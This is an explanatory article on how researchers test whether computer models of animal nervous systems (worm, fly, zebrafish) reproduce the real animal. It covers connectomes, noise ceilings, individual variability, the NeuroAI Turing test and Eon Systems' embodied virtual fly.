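# How to tell whether a simulated nervous system reproduces the real animal

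## What does it mean for a simulation to reproduce a nervous system?

A simulated nervous system is a computer model of an animal's nerve cells and the connections between them. Researchers have built them for the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, the larval zebrafish, the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* and parts of the mouse brain. They use these models to work out how neural circuits produce behaviour and to try out experiments before doing them on living tissue. Some also see the models as early steps towards a model of a human brain. Each use requires the model to resemble the animal in the ways that matter for that use, and neuroscientists have not yet agreed on how to check this. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), a survey of the field, puts the lack of standard evaluation criteria first among the challenges ahead.

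### Neurons, synapses and connectomes

A neuron is a cell that carries electrical signals. At rest, its inside is tens of millivolts more negative than its outside. Input from other neurons pushes this voltage up or down. If the voltage rises past a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down its output fibre. The fibre ends at synapses, junctions where the spike releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter onto the next cell. Some neurotransmitters excite the next cell, bringing it closer to firing, and others inhibit it. Many neurons also connect through gap junctions, small pores that let current pass directly from cell to cell. Neuromodulators such as dopamine act more slowly and over a wider area, changing how readily whole groups of neurons respond.

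The worm has about 300 neurons, the larval zebrafish about 100,000, the adult fly about 140,000, the mouse about 70 million and a human about 86 billion.

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, usually with the number of synapses in each connection. *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience* dates the word to 2005, but the first such map, of the worm, appeared in 1986, after researchers had spent a decade tracing neurons with felt-tip pens on printed microscope images. The method is still broadly the same. Technicians chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image every slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Researchers have now mapped the adult fly's entire central nervous system, which has 400 times as many neurons as the worm's and 7,000 times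 as many synapses, according to *Connectomes*, a review of the field by Kyllmann and Keesey (2026). The largest dense reconstruction in the mouse covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex.

### Measuring and controlling living neurons

A connectome comes from dead tissue, so evidence about activity has to come from other animals or from earlier in the same animal's life. Datasets that combine wiring and activity from one individual are very rare.

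Most large recordings use calcium imaging. Calcium ions enter a neuron when it fires a spike, and researchers can alter an animal's genes so that its neurons make a protein that glows in the presence of calcium. A microscope then films the brain, and the more active neurons look brighter. The technique covers tens of thousands of neurons in fish and flies and up to about a million in mouse cortex, but it is slow. Typical recordings take one to thirty images a second, and a spike lasts about a thousandth of a second, so individual spikes blur together in many types of neuron.

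Electrical recording detects voltage changes with millisecond precision, using an electrode in or near a neuron, but it covers a limited number of neurons at once. In patch clamping, the most exact form, the experimenter attaches an electrode to a single cell. The practical limit is about three neurons at once, according to an essay in Asterisk (2025) on simulating the worm. Modern probes with many contacts can record from hundreds or a few thousand neurons, but only those that lie along the probe.

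Neither technique yet captures a whole brain. The best recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons and about 80 percent of the larval zebrafish brain, usually for minutes or hours and often with the animal held still. A model of every neuron therefore makes many predictions that nobody can check yet.

Optogenetics lets researchers control neurons as well as watch them. They insert a gene for a light-sensitive channel into chosen cells, and light of the right colour then switches those cells on or off. In flies, a channel called CsChrimson activates neurons under red light, and another, GtACR1, silences them under green light. Geneticists have bred thousands of fly lines in which such a gene is active in only one or a few types of cell. Researchers can therefore test what a neuron's activity causes, while recordings alone show only what it correlates with.

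### From a wiring map to a running model

A connectome is a table of connections, and nothing in it moves. To turn it into a simulation, a modeller has to add a rule for how each neuron responds to its input. One of the simplest is the leaky integrate-and-fire rule. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, applied it to 127,400 neurons of the fly brain. For each neuron *i*, they used two equations:

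$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = \frac{g_i - (v_i - V_{rest})}{T_{mbr}} \qquad\qquad \frac{dg_i}{dt} = -\frac{g_i}{\tau}$$

Here *v* is the neuron's voltage and *g* is the input it is currently receiving from other neurons, which the model expresses in millivolts. The first equation pulls the voltage towards its resting value plus whatever input is present. The second makes each input fade. When another neuron *j* fires, the model waits for a short delay and then increases *g* by a weight:

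$$w_{ji} = (\text{number of synapses from } j \text{ to } i) \times (+1 \text{ or } -1) \times W_{syn}$$

The sign is positive if neuron *j* excites its targets and negative if it inhibits them. When the voltage reaches threshold, the neuron fires, its voltage returns to rest, and it cannot fire again for a short refractory period. The model gets its name because the neuron adds up its inputs, leaks back towards rest, and fires if the sum reaches threshold before it leaks away.

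| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the fly model | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| V_rest | Resting voltage, also the voltage after a spike | −52 mV | Earlier fly studies |
| V_threshold | Voltage at which the neuron fires | −45 mV | Earlier fly studies |
| T_mbr | Time over which the voltage leaks back to rest | 20 ms | Earlier fly studies |
| τ | Time over which an input fades | 5 ms | Earlier studies |
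| T_dly | Delay between a spike and its effect | 1.8 ms | Earlier studies |
| T_refractory | Pause after a spike | 2.2 ms | Earlier studies |
| Synapse count | Number of synapses from *j* to *i* | Differs for each pair | The connectome |
| Sign | Excitation or inhibition | +1 or −1 | Computer prediction of the neurotransmitter |
| W_syn | Effect of one synapse | 0.275 mV | Tuning by the modellers |

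A neuron's voltage must rise 7 millivolts from rest to reach the firing threshold. Solving the equations for one spike through one synapse gives a peak rise of about 0.04 millivolts, so a neuron would need roughly 160 synapses onto a resting partner to make it fire with a single spike. If the first neuron fired steadily 100 times a second, it would need about 50.

### What the map leaves out

Under the weight formula, ten synapses have twice the effect of five, and every synapse in the brain has the same strength. Real synapses differ in strength, and Kyllmann and Keesey warn that synapse counts do not translate directly into functional weights. Electron microscopy also reveals little about ion channels, the proteins that let charge cross the membrane. These channels determine how easily a neuron fires, how fast it recovers and whether it spikes at all (many neurons in the early stages of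 the fly's visual system do not).

Some maps also lack gap junctions. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* describes a worm connectome that includes them alongside chemical synapses, but nobody can identify them in the images behind the fly model, so Shiu and colleagues had to leave them out. They also left out neuromodulators. A connectome records one animal at one moment, so it contains no rule for how connections change as the animal learns.

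These omissions can matter even in a small circuit. *Understanding Brains* (Marder, 2015) describes a model circuit of five neurons, loosely based on one that controls a crab's stomach. Changing the strengths of the connections, while keeping the wiring fixed, was enough to produce a wide variety of activity patterns. Marder concludes that a connectome is necessary for understanding a circuit but is only a starting point.

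### Measured, guessed and trained parameters

Modellers fill these gaps in different ways, which affects what a later test can show. Some parameters are measured, such as the synapse counts in the fly model. These come from the brain it represents, apart from errors in the reconstruction. The membrane values are less well supported because they come from other studies and the model applies the same values to every neuron.

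Other parameters are guesses, usually informed ones. Glutamate excites some fly neurons and inhibits others, and nobody can yet predict which across the whole brain. Shiu and colleagues assumed that it always inhibits. When they made it excitatory instead, many predictions still held, but the model no longer predicted that bitter taste suppresses feeding. They also assumed that every neuron is silent until something stimulates it, so inhibiting an unstimulated neuron has no effect in the model, whereas in a living fly it can quieten a neuron that was already active.

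The remaining parameters are trained, meaning that the modeller or an algorithm adjusts them until the model does something in particular. The fly model has one such parameter, W_syn, which the team set so that strong stimulation of the sugar-sensing neurons drove a feeding motor neuron to about 80 percent of its maximum rate. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled the fly's motion-detecting pathways with 45,669 neurons, wired from connectome data, and 734 free parameters for the properties of the neurons and synapses. They used deep learning methods to adjust these parameters until the network could detect motion in video clips.

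A fair test of a model needs held-out data, meaning measurements that nobody used to build, tune or select the model. The fly model's feeding neuron responds to sugar at roughly the right strength, but this doesn't test the model, because the team tuned it to do so. Lappalainen and colleagues' model has 734 parameters, but they trained it on a task and used no recordings of neural activity, so every published recording from the cells it simulates was still available to test it.

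### Simulation and emulation

A model whose output matches the animal's may work the way the animal does, or it may produce the same output in some other way. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap for modelling the human brain, uses two terms from computer science to mark the difference. A simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation mimics the internal causes that produce them, at some chosen level of description.

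Sandberg and Bostrom also give a stricter version. They describe the brain as a state that changes at each moment according to a rule *f*, which takes in the current state and the input, and they assume that the state determines the output. A second system simulates the first if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same input, it gives the same output within a tolerance. It is an emulation if its rule is also *f*, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. They relax this for real brains, where noise and chaos would make even two perfect copies diverge.

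Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the distinction and illustrate it with a large language model trained on someone's diary. The model could convincingly imitate the diarist's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent something plausible, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the diarist's brain. An emulation of that brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. People also invent memories, however, so a good emulation should misremember in the same way as the diarist.

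Outside these definitions, "simulation" is also the everyday word for any computer model of a brain, including emulations. Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, told the Allen Institute in May 2026 that language models are "in a sense" brain simulators because they replicate some human behaviour. But in *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay for general readers, he writes that they are not brain simulators because their architecture differs from the brain's.

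### Levels of success and levels of detail

Emulation comes in degrees. Sandberg and Bostrom set out a ladder of success criteria:

| Level | Name | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at a given size scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a whole brain |
| 2 | Brain database | The scan and the parts list combined |
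| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A substantial range of basic brain activity typical of the species, such as a sleeping or waking state |
| 4 | Species generic brain emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species |
| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity closer to that of one particular brain than to any other |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | Ability to fill a social role, such as a job |
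| 6b | Mind emulation | The same kind of conscious experience as the original |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | Survival of the original person |

Levels 1 and 2 are data and do not yet count as emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom mostly set level 6 aside as too poorly understood to test. The step from level 4 to level 5 matters most in designing a test, because a level 4 simulation can be compared with any healthy fly, while a level 5 simulation has to be compared with the fly that supplied the brain. That fly is dead by the time its connectome exists, so its behaviour has to be recorded while it is alive.

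A second ladder, with eleven rungs, describes how finely a model represents the brain, from abstract information processing on the first rung to quantum interactions on the eleventh. Leaky integrate-and-fire networks are on the fourth rung. The fifth adds ion channels and membrane currents, and the sixth adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules. Most participants at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap thought that emulating a human brain would require a model between the fourth and sixth rungs.

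Stopping at any level of detail relies on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that finer detail affects what happens at that level only in ways a simple summary can capture. Computers have this property, so an emulator of an old games console can reproduce the console's bits and ignore the voltages in its circuits. Turbulent fluids lack it, and nobody knows at which scale, if any, brains have it. One worrying sign is that stimulating a single neuron can sway an animal's decision about what it senses. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no such scale exists.

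### The minimal brain emulation

The 2025 report tries to fix the point at which a model stops being a mere simulation. It grades models along seven dimensions and marks a minimum, which its authors call a minimal brain emulation. The web edition, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, lists five requirements, shown here in the third column:

| Dimension | Low end of the scale | Minimal brain emulation | High end of the scale |
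|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Random or artificial | Accurate connectome at the level of synapses | Same as the minimum |
| Neurons covered | A small circuit | About the whole brain | About the whole body |
| Cell types | One type | A diversity of types | Diverse types, possibly including cells other than neurons |
| Neuron model | Units without spikes | Point neurons, such as leaky integrate-and-fire | Neurons split into many compartments |
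| Timing | None, or only "before" and "after" | The timescale of spikes | Microseconds or faster |
| Plasticity (change with experience) | None | No requirement | Growth and pruning of connections |
| Neuromodulation | None | No requirement | Several interacting systems with feedback |

The last two rows are a notable concession. A model that cannot learn, and in which hunger changes nothing, could still qualify.

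Such a standard can be applied to the fly model of Shiu and colleagues, which has a real connectome and spiking point neurons. Its 127,400 neurons are about 91 percent of the fly's total. That is enough to count as a "whole brain" in the original report, which required 90 percent of neurons, but not in the web edition, which raised the threshold to 95 percent. The model probably falls short on cell types as well, since its neurons differ only in their wiring and in whether they excite or inhibit.

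Zanichelli and colleagues state explicitly that reaching the baseline does not show whether a model is faithful. The baseline concerns what the model contains, while fidelity is how closely the model's predictions match the animal on a stated set of measurements. A model could include every neuron and synapse and still predict badly because its builders guessed the synaptic strengths wrong.

### Fidelity to what, and for what purpose?

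A simulation has to be judged against a stated set of measurements because no model matches an animal in every respect. Linssen and Koene (2025) argue in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* that a real system has no single correct scale or level of description. Modellers choose one to suit their purpose and budget. Each added variable requires data to set its value and computing power to simulate it, and halving the simulation's time step typically doubles the computation.

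Judgements of the fly model differ for this reason. Shiu and colleagues wanted to predict which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. They consider the model's exact firing rates unlikely to be right, so they interpret broad differences between conditions instead. The *Asterisk* essay sets a stricter standard: a simulated animal should behave like the real one, react to a poke as the real one would, and not drift away from it over time. The essay concludes that, by this standard, the fly model "isn't really a simulation". Both assessments can be correct, since they concern different purposes.

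Adding detail to a model does not reliably make it more faithful either. Marder argues that as models become more realistic they "inevitably become more wrong", since every added detail brings approximations and unknowns. Linssen and Koene expect detailed mechanistic models to predict better, especially in situations outside the data used to fit them. The two views are compatible if the added details rest on good measurements, but for most nervous systems they currently do not.

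Some would ask why the mechanism should matter at all. Aeroplanes fly without feathers or flapping wings, and a weather forecast based on the statistics of previous days can sometimes match one that simulates the atmosphere. In the philosophy of mind, David Chalmers has argued that replacing a brain's neurons one by one with digital chips would leave the person's conscious experience unchanged. Mazviita Chirimuuta replies that a chip able to match a neuron's inputs and outputs perfectly would have to be close to a duplicate of the neuron. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* discusses this exchange and takes the middle position that a duplicate needs only the causal powers relevant to the phenomenon in question. By this standard, an artificial heart duplicates a heart, although it contains no muscle.

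The functional view is right for some purposes. An engineer who wants a robot to avoid obstacles the way a fly does can ignore the fly's neurons, and someone forecasting how far a worm will crawl under familiar conditions may do best with a statistical model of past crawling. The view is weaker for conditions that nobody has recorded, as with the diarist's childhood, and it fails for many of the questions that biologists ask. For example, a model can predict how the death of one type of neuron affects feeding only if it contains something corresponding to that type that a researcher can remove.

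## How closely could even a perfect copy match the animal?

Even if a model had every neuron, connection and synaptic strength correct, its predictions would disagree with recordings, because an animal responds differently each time, animals of one species differ from each other, and instruments make errors. A fish that sees the same moving stripes twice produces different activity each time, because its synapses release neurotransmitter somewhat unpredictably and its alertness and background activity change between viewings. Microscopes and electrodes add noise, and the software that reconstructs a connectome misses some synapses and adds false ones. A tester needs to know how large these mismatches are before attributing the rest to the model.

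### The noise ceiling

Researchers usually score predicted activity by its correlation with the recording. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the two rise and fall together. Even a perfect model scores below 1 against a noisy recording, and the best score it could reach is called the noise ceiling.

Suppose a researcher shows an animal the same film twice and records one neuron each time. Each recording *Y* is the sum of a signal *S*, which the film evokes every time, and noise *N*, which is new each time and unrelated to the signal. *Task-guided cross-subject latent alignment* (2026) uses this description to derive ceilings for human brain scans. The two recordings have only the signal in common, so their correlation equals the signal's share of the total variance:

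$$\text{corr}(Y_1, Y_2) = \frac{\text{var}(S)}{\text{var}(S) + \text{var}(N)}$$

If the recordings correlate at 0.64, then 64 percent of the variance is signal and 36 percent is noise. A perfect noise-free model outputs *S* itself. Only one side of the comparison now contains noise, and the correlation rises to the square root of the signal's share:

$$\text{corr}(S, Y) = \sqrt{\frac{\text{var}(S)}{\text{var}(S) + \text{var}(N)}} = \sqrt{0.64} = 0.8$$

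An exact copy of the animal can score lower than a model that predicts only the average response, because the copy adds noise of its own. If that noise were independent of the noise in the recordings and equally large, the copy would be equivalent to a second recording and would score 0.64. If half the noise in the recordings came from the microscope, which the copy lacks, it would score about 0.71.

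Averaging removes this penalty. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, give the ceiling for an average of *n* recordings, in which the noise variance shrinks to var(*N*)/*n*. In the example above, the best possible scores are:

| Recordings averaged | Noise-free model | Noisy copy, run once | Noisy copy, averaged over as many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
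| 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 16 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

### Turning a raw score into a fair one

Researchers normalise a score by dividing it by the ceiling. If a model's predictions correlate at 0.6 with a single recording and the ceiling is 0.8, its normalised score is 0.75. Squaring this gives the share of the explainable variance that the model explains, about 56 percent. *TRIBE* (2025), a model that predicts human brain scans, has an average normalised correlation of 0.54, or about 30 percent of the explainable variance.

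Maier and colleagues describe the common mistake of treating the correlation between repeated recordings as the highest correlation a model can reach. In the example, this would put the ceiling at 0.64, and the model's 0.6 would look like 94 percent of the possible score.

A high score also shows only that a model captures the explainable variance, which excludes activity that did not repeat. *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents* (Keller, Tornell and colleagues, 2025) reports that its simulated fish capture the explainable variance in the behaviour and whole-brain activity of larval zebrafish. The simulated fish run on a general-purpose artificial network with no zebrafish connectome, so they can reach the ceiling without being emulations.

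Nobody can observe the noise-free signal, so researchers have to estimate the ceiling. One way is to split the repeated recordings into two halves, average each half and correlate the two averages. Each of these averages is noisier than the average of the full set, so researchers use the Spearman–Brown correction to convert the half-set correlation *r* into 2*r*/(1 + *r*). The square root of the result is the ceiling for the full average.

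This works well when the repeats come from one animal in a steady state. Some experiments show each individual the stimulus only once, and researchers treat different individuals as the repeats. Maier and colleagues show mathematically that the estimated ceiling is then too low, because real differences between individuals are counted as noise. Suppose the noise-free responses of any two animals correlate at 0.75, and each animal's recordings are as noisy as before. Correlating each animal's recordings with the average of many others would give a ceiling of about 0.69, although a model fitted to each animal separately could still reach 0.8. Models often score above ceilings estimated across individuals.

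Noise that repeats from trial to trial, such as a slow drift in the instrument, instead raises the estimated ceiling because it looks like signal. When only a lower bound on the ceiling is available, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting a range from the raw score to the raw score divided by that bound. For example, a raw score of 0.6 with a lower bound of 0.69 would be reported as "between 0.6 and 0.87". They checked their results on simulated data and human brain recordings, but not on recordings from single neurons.

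### Why moment-by-moment comparison breaks down

A noise ceiling is easiest to interpret when a stimulus drives the activity. An animal left to itself is harder to predict, because what it does next depends on its own previous state. If the brain's dynamics are chaotic, a small initial difference δ₀ between the copy and the animal grows roughly exponentially:

$$\delta(t) \approx \delta_0 e^{\lambda t}$$

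Here λ is the growth rate. If differences doubled every tenth of a second, an error of one part in a thousand would grow as large as the quantity itself after one second. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately would extend useful prediction by only one second.

Copies can also drift apart without chaos, when small errors accumulate and nothing corrects them. The fly has an internal compass, a ring-like circuit in which a bump of activity marks the direction the fly is facing. *Reconstruction Differences Rival Individual Differences in the Fly Compass Connectome* (Yad and Nabila, 2026) used existing recordings from 15 flies to measure how far the bump slipped relative to the fly's true heading. Over 40 seconds in darkness, the mean squared slip was 40.4 square radians, or a typical slip of about one full turn. With a bright visual cue it was 5.2 square radians, or about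 a third of a turn. A perfect copy of a fly, started with the same heading in the dark, could therefore be pointing in a different direction from the original within a minute.

Researchers can still compare the speed of the drift. In darkness, a good model of the compass should lose its heading about as fast as flies do, and it should drift more slowly when a landmark is visible. Yad and Nabila could not run this test on their own models, which contain no randomness and so do not drift randomly.

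Researchers can use the same approach to compare other behaviour and neural activity, such as how long bouts of swimming last, how often a worm reverses, how strongly a neuron responds to a stimulus on average and how much that response varies. Two animals can match on all of these measures without ever doing the same thing at the same moment. Pass marks for such measures, including those set by the worm-simulation project OpenWorm, have to allow for the variation among real animals.

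Comparing the distribution of a worm's speeds ignores the order of its movements. Shuffling the movements would leave that distribution unchanged but destroy every sequence of actions, so a test also needs statistics that depend on order. Moment-by-moment comparison remains useful over short periods, before the copy and the animal have had time to diverge.

### Genetically identical worms have different wiring

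The worm has a reputation for fixed wiring, and laboratory worms can be genetically identical, so we might expect individuals to differ little. In *Connectomes across development reveal principles of brain maturation* (2021), Witvliet, Mulcahy and colleagues reconstructed the brains of eight such worms, from newly hatched larvae to two adults. They counted two cells as connected if at least one chemical synapse joined them. To separate differences between individuals from the effects of age, they sorted the connections into those that kept their relative strength, those that changed consistently as worms grew, and those that varied with no consistent trend and were missing from some animals.

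About 43 percent of connections were variable. They were weak, averaging 1.4 synapses each in adults, compared with 6.6 for stable connections, and they held only 16 percent of all synapses. Two worms therefore look more alike when a researcher counts synapses rather than connections. Connections from motor neurons varied least, and those from neurons that release neuromodulators varied most.

The worms differ more at a finer scale. *Emergence of clustered synapses during the development of a nervous system* compared clusters of neighbouring synapses across genetically identical adults and found that only about 40 percent were preserved, rising to about 50 percent for pairs of neurons that shared more than a few synapses.

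A model wired from one worm will therefore contain many weak connections that another worm lacks. These connections may have little effect on behaviour, but anatomy alone cannot show whether that is true. A tester can at least avoid penalising a model for them. When *Comparative connectomics of two distantly related nematode species* compared *C. elegans* with another nematode, it used the connections present in all ten available *C. elegans* samples to define what the species shared.

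### Are the differences in the fly or in the map?

Two connectomes can also differ because two teams processed their images differently. To separate these differences from biological ones, researchers need more than one reconstruction of the same animal. Yad and Nabila assembled nine versions of the fly's compass circuit, each with 409 to 434 neurons. Four came from different flies. The other five were alternative reconstructions of those flies, each with one processing step changed: the filter that removes weak connections, the amount of human proofreading, or the software that detects synapses.

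The versions were compared by how connection strength depends on the angle between two neurons' positions on the compass. The distance between two versions is 0 when their patterns are identical and 1 when the patterns do not overlap.

| What differs between the two versions | Wiring distance |
|---|---|
| Filtering, same fly | 0.022 and 0.038 |
| Proofreading, same fly | 0.000 in one fly, 0.104 in another |
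| Synapse-detection software, same fly | 0.084 and 0.090 |
| The fly | 0.108 to 0.212 |

Changing the synapse detector changed the measured wiring about 80 percent as much as the smallest difference between flies. On three other distance measures, it was 56 to 115 percent. The detector comparison used only one fly, and one of the two detectors is older. Differences in processing also account for part of the distances between flies, because only one pair of flies went through closely related processing. How much individuality contributes is therefore unknown, and it could be less than the last row suggests.

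Yad and Nabila then tested whether these differences matter to a working model. They took 40 networks that used the wiring of the four flies and trained them to remember a heading after a brief cue. Training adjusted the strength of each neuron or cell type but left the wiring fixed. Thirty-six networks learned the task, with errors of 0.3 to 1.6 degrees, compared with 90 degrees for guessing.

These accurate networks were fragile. Changing all the weights by 1 percent raised the error to 10 to 28 degrees. When the researchers moved a network's trained settings onto another fly's wiring, the error was about as large as guessing would give, with a median of 82 to 92 degrees depending on the pair of flies. Some networks also failed on a differently filtered map of their own fly, even though the wiring distance between the two maps was only 0.022. Poor matching of neurons does not explain these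 failures, because using the same procedure to move settings back onto the original wiring preserved performance.

In a further, exploratory experiment, Yad and Nabila added noise during training, which made the networks more robust but less precise. After moving a network to a new map, they also readjusted about 30 numbers, one for each cell type. When the filtering changed, this cut the median error from 45 to 8 degrees. The error fell only from 83 to 61 degrees when the synapse detector changed, and from 88 to 57 when the fly changed. The last two results were not statistically distinguishable, so switching to a new map of the same fly disrupted the networks about as much as switching to a new fly.

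Living flies have a working compass even though their wiring differs, so the fragility probably comes from how the models were trained. Yad and Nabila similarly think that this kind of memory needs finely balanced weights, and that ordinary training doesn't make a network tolerate small errors in them. They tested one kind of network on one task, and other models may be less fragile. Still, a model that fails on a second map of the animal it simulates has not been shown to capture that animal's circuit. Yad and Nabila recommend running this check, along with the 1 percent change in weights, before interpreting a trained model.

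### Using other animals as the standard

If animals of one species differ, it seems unreasonable to require a general model of the species to match any of them exactly. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) propose that a model should differ from an animal no more than animals differ from each other. In Alan Turing's original test, a machine passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from a person's. The NeuroAI version also compares internal activity.

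The tester chooses a measure of distance and calculates it between every pair of animals, then between the model and each animal. The tester compares the two sets of distances with a statistical test. The model passes if the test finds no significant difference and the model's distances are not systematically larger.

Measurement noise makes two animals look less alike than they are, so the comparison must first correct for it. For correlations, the basic correction divides the raw value by the square root of the product of the two animals' reliabilities. An animal's reliability is how well repeated recordings from it agree with each other. In the earlier example, recordings from two animals would correlate at 0.48, and each animal's reliability is 0.64. The corrected similarity is 0.48/√(0.64 × 0.64), or 0.75, and a model would have to match that.

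Some models already resemble an animal's brain activity almost as closely as two animals resemble each other. Feather and colleagues report that models reach about 90 percent of the similarity between animals in an object-recognition area of the macaque brain, and nearly 90 percent in mouse visual cortex. In part of the monkey frontal cortex, the best models remain far below the similarity between animals.

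The standard can be too lenient when data are scarce. Feather and colleagues accept that recording too few neurons or stimuli makes animals look less alike than they are, which makes the standard easier for a model to meet. Using too few animals can also make it too lenient. Three animals give only three distances between animals and three from the model, and with those a two-sided rank-sum test, one of the tests they suggest, cannot give a *p*-value below 0.1, so no model could fail at the usual 0.05 level. In any case, failing to find a difference is weak evidence of equivalence. Showing equivalence requires deciding in advance how large a difference would be acceptable.

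Another weakness, which more data would not remove, is that a model of the average animal can match individual animals more closely than another real animal does. If noise-free responses correlate at 0.75 between any two animals, the average of many animals correlates with each of them at √0.75, or 0.87. The calculation is the same as for the noise ceiling, with differences between individuals in place of noise. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that a model may surpass the similarity between brains in this way. Their definition, read strictly, would reject such a model because its distances from the animals differ from the distances between animals, but a tester who checks only whether the model is too far away would pass it.

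An average across animals may not resemble any one of them. If half the flies in an experiment always turn left and the other half always turn right, the average fly goes straight. Standard practice can encourage models that match the average. *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) describes a common way to estimate the noise ceiling, the best performance any model could achieve, in comparisons of how brains represent stimuli. This method uses the group average's performance as the ceiling.

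Feather and colleagues suggest a stricter test for models that include a source of variation, such as different random starting points for training. The models should differ from one another as much as real animals do. In the turning example, they would have to include both left-turners and right-turners.

An emulation of one particular animal must match that animal better than a model of the average animal would. With the numbers used here, a single recording from the animal would correlate at 0.80 with a noise-free copy of it, 0.69 with a model of the average animal, and 0.60 with a noise-free copy of a different animal.

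## Is it enough that the simulated animal moves like the real one?

Behaviour is the easiest thing to record from an animal, so it is an obvious first test of a simulation. The usual method is to connect a model of the nervous system to a simulated body, so that movement changes the model's sensory input. This is called an embodied model. Even if the simulated animal walks, swims or feeds like the real one, the model of its nervous system may be wrong. Several embodied fly models appeared in 2026, and one of them walked convincingly with the wiring of a worm.

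### How researchers measure movement

Researchers compare a model's movement with an animal's by measuring how each joint's angle changes over time. For example, they film a walking fly from several sides, and software locates each joint in every frame, reconstructs its position in three dimensions, and calculates the angles from these positions. The simplest score is the average difference between the animal's joint angles and the model's over time.

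That score is very sensitive to timing. Suppose a leg joint swings smoothly back and forth with amplitude *A*, and the model's joint makes exactly the same movement but lags behind by a phase φ. The difference between the two is:

$$A\sin(\omega t) - A\sin(\omega t - \varphi) = 2A\sin(\varphi/2)\cos(\omega t - \varphi/2)$$

When the lag φ is 60 degrees, or one sixth of a step, 2 sin(φ/2) equals 1, so the error is as large as if the model's leg had not moved at all. Researchers therefore line up the steps before comparing joint angles, or use measures that don't depend on when a step began.

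Gait, the pattern of coordination between the legs, is one such measure. Walking flies typically use a tripod gait, in which the front and hind legs on one side step together with the middle leg on the other side while the remaining three legs stay on the ground. If each leg's step runs from 0 to 360 degrees, legs in the same tripod differ by about 0 degrees and legs in opposite tripods by about 180. A model fly should show the same differences, and they should change with walking speed as they do in the animal.

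Worms have no joints, so researchers trace the midline of the body and measure its angle at many points from head to tail. A statistical method called principal component analysis then finds a few basic shapes that, added together in different amounts, reproduce the postures in the film:

$$\theta(s,t) \approx a_1(t)\,u_1(s) + a_2(t)\,u_2(s) + a_3(t)\,u_3(s) + a_4(t)\,u_4(s)$$

Here θ is the body's angle at distance *s* from the head at time *t*, measured relative to the average posture. The shapes *u* are fixed, and the amounts *a* change as the worm moves. Four shapes are enough to describe most postures of a crawling worm. Two of them look like waves, one shifted along the body relative to the other. A graph of their amounts, *a*₁ against *a*₂, traces a circle when the worm crawls forwards and runs in the opposite direction when it backs up. A modeller can check whether the graph for a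 simulated worm circles at the right speed and reverses as often as the graph for a real one.

For longer stretches of behaviour, researchers label each moment with an action, such as walking, grooming or feeding. They measure how long each bout lasts and count how often one action follows another. Suppose real flies groom after 70 percent of their meals and walk away after the other 30 percent, while simulated flies do the reverse. Both could take identical steps and spend the same total time on each action, so the difference would appear only in the counts of which action follows which.

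These comparisons need held-out data too. Many embodied models learn to move by imitating recorded animals, so a good match to those recordings mainly shows that the training worked.

### Eon Systems' embodied fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that wants to emulate brains, released a video of a virtual fly. The fly follows taste cues towards slices of banana, stops to clean itself when virtual dust builds up, walks on and begins to eat. The company's technical post *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the loop that produces this behaviour.

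The loop starts with the senses. Sugar on the virtual fly's legs or mouthparts activates sugar-sensing neurons in the brain model, and dust activates touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae. The brain model, the leaky integrate-and-fire network of Shiu and colleagues, then calculates how activity spreads over the next 15 milliseconds. Eon also feeds activity from the visual model of Lappalainen and colleagues into the matching neurons, but calls this input somewhat "decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does.

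Next, the software reads the activity of a few neurons and converts it into commands for the body:

| Command | Neurons that supply it |
|---|---|
| Turn left or right | DNa01 and DNa02 |
| Walk forwards | oDN1 |
| Groom the antennae | Antennal descending neurons |
| Feed | MN9, a motor neuron of the proboscis (the extendable mouthpart) |

Apart from MN9, these are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The model has no nerve cord, so the commands go to controllers in NeuroMechFly, a simulated body that has 87 joints and takes its shape from an X-ray scan of a real fly. These controllers had already learned to imitate how real flies walk, and Eon modified them only slightly. They move the joints for 15 milliseconds, the movement changes what the simulated fly senses, and the loop starts again.

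The brain model therefore supplies a few numbers about 67 times a second. It can influence when the simulated fly turns or grooms, but it plays no part in placing the six legs. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord control leg placement, according to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critical essay about the demonstration.

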